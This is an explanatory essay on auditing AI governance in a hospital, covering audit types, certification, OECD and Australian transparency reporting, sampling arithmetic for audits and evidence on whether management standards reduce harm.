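Suppose the lead radiographer stopped making the quarterly count of missed cancers in July, when a colleague left. The register still names an owner, a measure and a trigger, so everything appears to be in order. Some kinds of check would be much more likely than others to reveal the problem:

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss | Would it reveal the missing count? |
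|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Gaps that the owner knows about and will admit | Honest mistakes and false answers | Only if the radiographer admits it |
| Internal audit | Missing, late or contradictory records | Assumptions that everyone in the hospital shares | Yes, if the auditor asks for the latest list of cases |
| Peer review by another hospital | Weak reasoning and odd local habits | Anything outside a short visit | Probably, if the visitor knows radiology |
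| Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 | Roles, audits and corrections that exist only on paper | Whether a particular system works well | Only if the auditor happens to choose this tool |
| Regulator's inspection | Serious breaches, including some the hospital would prefer to hide | Whatever happens between visits | Only if an inspector comes and asks |
| Public reporting | Omissions and changes that outsiders can see | Whether the statements are true | No |

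Self-declaration is the only checking method that takes little enough work to cover all 120 systems every quarter. It works better if owners have to enter the date and result of the last measurement instead of confirming that they monitor the system. A busy owner can tick "yes" without thinking, but would have to invent a figure to hide a missing measurement.

An internal auditor can see any file but works for the same chief executive as everyone else. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that outsiders have less of a conflict of interest but may not get the data they need. They also distinguish between an audit, which mainly examines a system's results after release, and assurance, which also examines how people built the system and can begin much earlier. Their method includes separate interview questions for each role, from leaders to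 the people the system affects. They tried it on a document-tagging tool in a large company and a tool that allocates housing help in a public agency, and found problems specific to each.

This evidence is early because the same team designed and applied the method. The separate interviews are still worth copying. If the auditor separately asks the lead radiographer, the developer and the clinical safety officer, "Who counts the missed cancers?", each may name one of the others.

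Peer review costs little if hospitals exchange staff for a day. Two hospitals that review each other may both be lenient, since each will soon be reviewed in turn. With three hospitals, the first can review the second, the second the third, and the third the first, so that no hospital reviews its own reviewer.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an outside auditor has examined how the organisation manages AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for those auditors' competence, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The hospital should ask a supplier whether its certifier follows that standard and which parts of the company the certificate covers, since a valid certificate could cover the head office but not a team elsewhere that built the product. The certifier also depends on the supplier's fees, so the hospital has reason to prefer one that an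 accreditation body supervises.

Nobody checks the two DCB standards nationally, but the NHS does have a cyber security scheme in which independent assessors judge organisations against a national framework. The NHS expects these assessors to use their professional judgement, and its list of suggested documents is optional, so an organisation can't pass just by producing the suggested documents. But two assessors may reach different verdicts on the same evidence, so a similar scheme for AI would need a second assessor for some assessments, like the second grading of risk tiers.

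### Public statements and borrowed wording

Public reporting lets customers, patients and journalists do some of the checking. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the largest voluntary reporting scheme for AI. Companies and other bodies report how they apply the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed for developers of advanced AI. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* covers the 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written descriptions, so readers can count how many organisations have a practice and see how they carry it out.

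OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, finds that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, and 20 of those report specific ways to identify the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and memory that the agent can use and the systems it connects to. This gap is important because assessing the model alone would not cover the booking agent's permission to cancel appointments.

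The OECD does not check whether these claims are true. Its staff confirm that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. Some of the other 18 organisations may also assess whole systems but not have described doing so. Because reporting is voluntary, the figures may also make the industry look better than it is. A buyer can still use a report to prepare questions for a supplier.

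Since February 2025, most Australian federal bodies have had to publish a statement about their use of AI. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements*, these statements should make it easy for the public to understand how an agency uses AI and what safeguards it has.

Many transparency statements contain very little information. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) examined 110 of them and found that 19 only repeated or paraphrased the standard. Fourteen did not address human oversight, and half of those came from bodies that use AI. In five cases, the researchers couldn't tell whether the body used AI. Neither the policy nor the standard includes a penalty for non-compliance.

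*The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 101 statements and found that 92% mentioned monitoring. Agencies handling benefits and other social services routinely promised that a human would make the final decision, but they generally did not explain how that person reviews the AI's output or how often they overrule it. The hospital could truthfully publish that a radiologist reads every X-ray, even if radiologists were skimming the images the tool had not flagged.

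Most agencies start their AI statements from wording that the Digital Transformation Agency publishes (APS AI Tracker, *Reading the data*). *APS AI Tracker* (Swift, 2025) saves a copy of every statement each day and measures how much of the text is the agency's own. By mid-2026, the 112 statements contained 175 clusters of shared wording, and the health department's statement had no original text (APS AI Tracker, *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*).

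Shared text does not prove neglect, because agencies under the same policy have the same duties, and Pan and colleagues found that small agencies often rely on a larger department's IT and governance. But if a statement would be equally true with another agency's name on it, the public learns nothing specific about this agency, even if the wording is original.

Keeping old versions of agencies' statements also makes changes visible, so an agency can no longer weaken a promise unnoticed. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources* shows, for example, that the department added about 5,700 characters to its statement in August 2026. The tracker doesn't show whether the new text is accurate.

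The number of missing statements is unclear. Pan and colleagues could not find statements for 72 bodies, Weatherall and colleagues could not find them for 30, and the tracker lists three agencies that have yet to publish. The searches were done at different times and started from different lists of who was supposed to publish. The Digital Transformation Agency now maintains a central list of links, which should help. A hospital without a complete register would have the same trouble working out its own compliance rate.

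A statement can also follow the rules and still omit information that matters to the public. The tax office does not count rules-based analytics as AI, so its statement need not cover them. In October 2025, Australia's information regulator reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that for 74% of them, public information did not show that they were doing so. Some may not have automated any decisions, but citizens could not tell from the public information.

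Pan and colleagues conclude that transparency about an organisation cannot replace assurance of its individual systems. The hospital should publish figures, such as how many systems are in each tier, how many have overdue reviews and how many it switched off during the year, because somebody could later disprove them much more easily than a general claim like "We monitor all our AI systems".

### What a clean sample shows

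A proper audit of an AI system means opening its files, questioning its owner and repeating a measurement. If this takes eight hours per system, auditing all 120 of the hospital's systems would take 960 hours a year, while auditing 30 would take 240. If the auditor picks 30 at random and all of them pass, some of the other 90 may still fall short, so the chief executive cannot yet tell the board that the whole hospital complies with its standards.

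But nine of the 120 systems could be failing. The sample will be clean if all nine happen to be among the 90 that the auditor did not pick. The chance of that for the first failing system is 90 in 120. If it is among the 90, the chance for the second is 89 in 119, and the calculation continues in the same way for all nine:

90/120 × 89/119 × 88/118 × … × 82/112 = 0.068

If nine systems were failing, the auditor would still draw a clean sample about 7% of the time. With ten failing systems, the figure would fall just below 5%, the usual cut-off. After a clean sample, the chief executive can therefore claim at most that probably fewer than ten systems are failing. Even this assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. An auditor who recognised only 70% of failures would report a clean sample about 17% of the time when nine systems were failing.

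A random sample also treats the stationery system as though it were as dangerous as the X-ray tool. Suppose the register has 20 high-tier systems, 40 medium and 60 low. The auditor could spend the same number of visits differently:

| Tier | Systems | Random sample of 30, on average | Sample by tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Medium | 40 | 10 | 7 |
| Low | 60 | 15 | 3 |

If three of the high-tier systems were failing, there is a 42% chance that the random sample would include none of them. The sample by tier includes every high-tier system, so the auditor would miss those failures only by making a mistake.

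Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a US programme that allocated some workplace safety inspections at random. They estimated that inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where a visit would help most. Choosing those with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. These estimates come from a model, since nobody tried either method. Still, they suggest that a hospital can get most of the benefit of targeting its checks by starting with its most dangerous systems.

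With this approach, the auditor learns very little about the low tier. If six of its 60 systems were failing, an auditor who visited three at random would miss all six 72% of the time. The hospital can accept that for systems that could cause only inconvenience, provided they are in the right tier. The auditor should therefore choose the medium and low systems at random, without warning their owners, and begin each visit by checking that the system is in the right tier.

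The results also need weighting. Suppose all the high-tier systems pass, but one of the seven medium-tier systems and one of the three low-tier systems fail. The failure rate in the sample is two out of 30, or 7%. But each medium-tier system in the sample represents nearly six on the register, and each low-tier one represents 20, so a better estimate is about 26 failing systems out of 120, or 21%. With so few visits, the true number could be very different, but the auditor should look at more low-tier systems before reporting that 93% comply.

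### Whether following a standard makes people safer

Passing an audit is only worthwhile if the standards prevent harm. There is little research on AI standards, so the best evidence comes from older management standards in factories and offices, where injuries are easier to count.

The most informative study concerns OHSAS 18001, a workplace-safety standard that was the basis for the current ISO 45001. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from US workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injuries changed over time.

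Suppose both groups start with 8 injuries per 100 workers, and the rate falls to 7.5 in the uncertified group and 6 in the certified group. A before-and-after comparison of the certified group shows a 25% reduction, but some of that would have happened without the standard. Comparing 6 with 7.5 gives a 20% reduction, which is also what the researchers estimated for injury and illness cases from the real data.

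Matching can't account for everything. A company might appoint an energetic safety manager who both applies for the certificate and repairs the machines, and the standard would get credit for the effect of the repairs. Even so, this is fairly strong evidence that a management standard can reduce harm.

Other studies found smaller effects. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examined nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Injury rates fell slightly among those that adopted ISO 9001, the general quality standard, but total injury costs did not. *From Quality Control to Labor Protection*, a study of 92 countries, associates a 1% rise in ISO 9001 certificates with a 0.04% fall in the injury rate. Doubling a country's certificates would correspond to an injury rate about 3% lower. The link was stronger where the law gave workers little protection, so a voluntary standard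 may add less where regulation is strict.

*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2015) found no overall effect on injuries in six Iranian companies, three of them certified. Injuries fell significantly at one certified company, but they had been falling there for years before certification. Six companies are too few to rule out a 20% improvement. The study is more useful as a warning about data, because the researchers suspected that companies had left some injuries unrecorded, perhaps deliberately, especially after certification.

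The hospital could have the opposite problem. Staff who have just been trained on AI incidents will probably report more of them, so the new rules will seem to have made things worse. Counting missed cancers avoids this problem.

There are reasons to expect both more and less from AI standards. In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) studied 211 US manufacturers and found that certification helped most where operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part quickly affects others. A hospital's connected software fits that description quite well. However, harm from an AI error can take longer to notice than a workplace injury such as a broken arm, since a patient may not learn of a missed cancer for months. Suppliers also update AI far more often than factories replace their machines, so a certificate may describe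 a version that no longer exists. Kim and colleagues did not try to show that a better process causes better results, and say that this would take long-term studies across several fields.

The early difference between certified and uncertified workplaces is useful to a hospital choosing a supplier. If careful suppliers are more likely to get certified, a certificate is a sign of a careful supplier, even if certification changed nothing. The difference does not help a hospital decide whether to get certified itself, because the hospital would gain only the improvements that the standard causes.

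When NHS England revises the DCB standards, it could test whether outside inspections reduce harm. If it introduced them in a random order, with some trusts starting a year before others, researchers could compare harm in the two groups during that year. The trusts that started later would lose little, since none of them has such inspections now.

### Enforcement, staff and simpler rules

Oskrochi and colleagues argue that self-regulation is clearly failing and that the revised standards need external accountability. Johnson and colleagues' study of randomised inspections gives this view some support. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%, so external inspections can prevent harm.

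But enforcement would not give the hospital more safety officers. It has 80 systems to assess and 2,080 hours of officers' time a year. If a regulator gave it a year to finish, each assessment would get 26 hours instead of 60, even if the officers did nothing else. The officers would probably copy old hazard logs, and the hospital would have 80 documents that made its systems look safe. Managers might also regrade some systems to take them out of scope. The US deadline of April 2026 raised the same possibility.

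More staff would help with the backlog, and Oskrochi and colleagues also want more officers, with protected time and better training. They report that officers typically qualify after only 9 to 12 hours of instruction. If the money comes without checks, though, a trust could hire an officer and then give that person other work. The hospital should therefore have to report how many hours its officers spend on safety and how many assessments they finish.

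Simpler rules would be the cheapest improvement. Much of the confusion in the NHS replies was about which systems the standards cover, which a list of worked examples might resolve but a fine would not. Oskrochi and colleagues also recommend a central database of manufacturers' safety cases. If 100 trusts use the same product and each spends three hours obtaining and filing its documents, a database could save nearly 300 hours on that product.

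It makes sense to start by enforcing what organisations can already do. Any trust can list its systems, name their owners and admit how many have no safety case, so a regulator could reasonably penalise trusts that refuse to do this within six months. High-tier systems should come next, with a deadline based on the staff hours available and extra staff where there are too few hours. If a regulator demanded full compliance for every system at once, the results would mostly show which trusts were good at producing documents.

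Penalties should be heavier for hiding a problem than for having one. If the radiology department reports in July that nobody has time to count missed cancers, the hospital should find someone to do it. If the department reports a count that it never made, the clinical safety officer should switch the tool off until an outsider has checked the figures. Treating both cases the same would teach departments to keep quiet, and the auditor would have to find every problem without their help.
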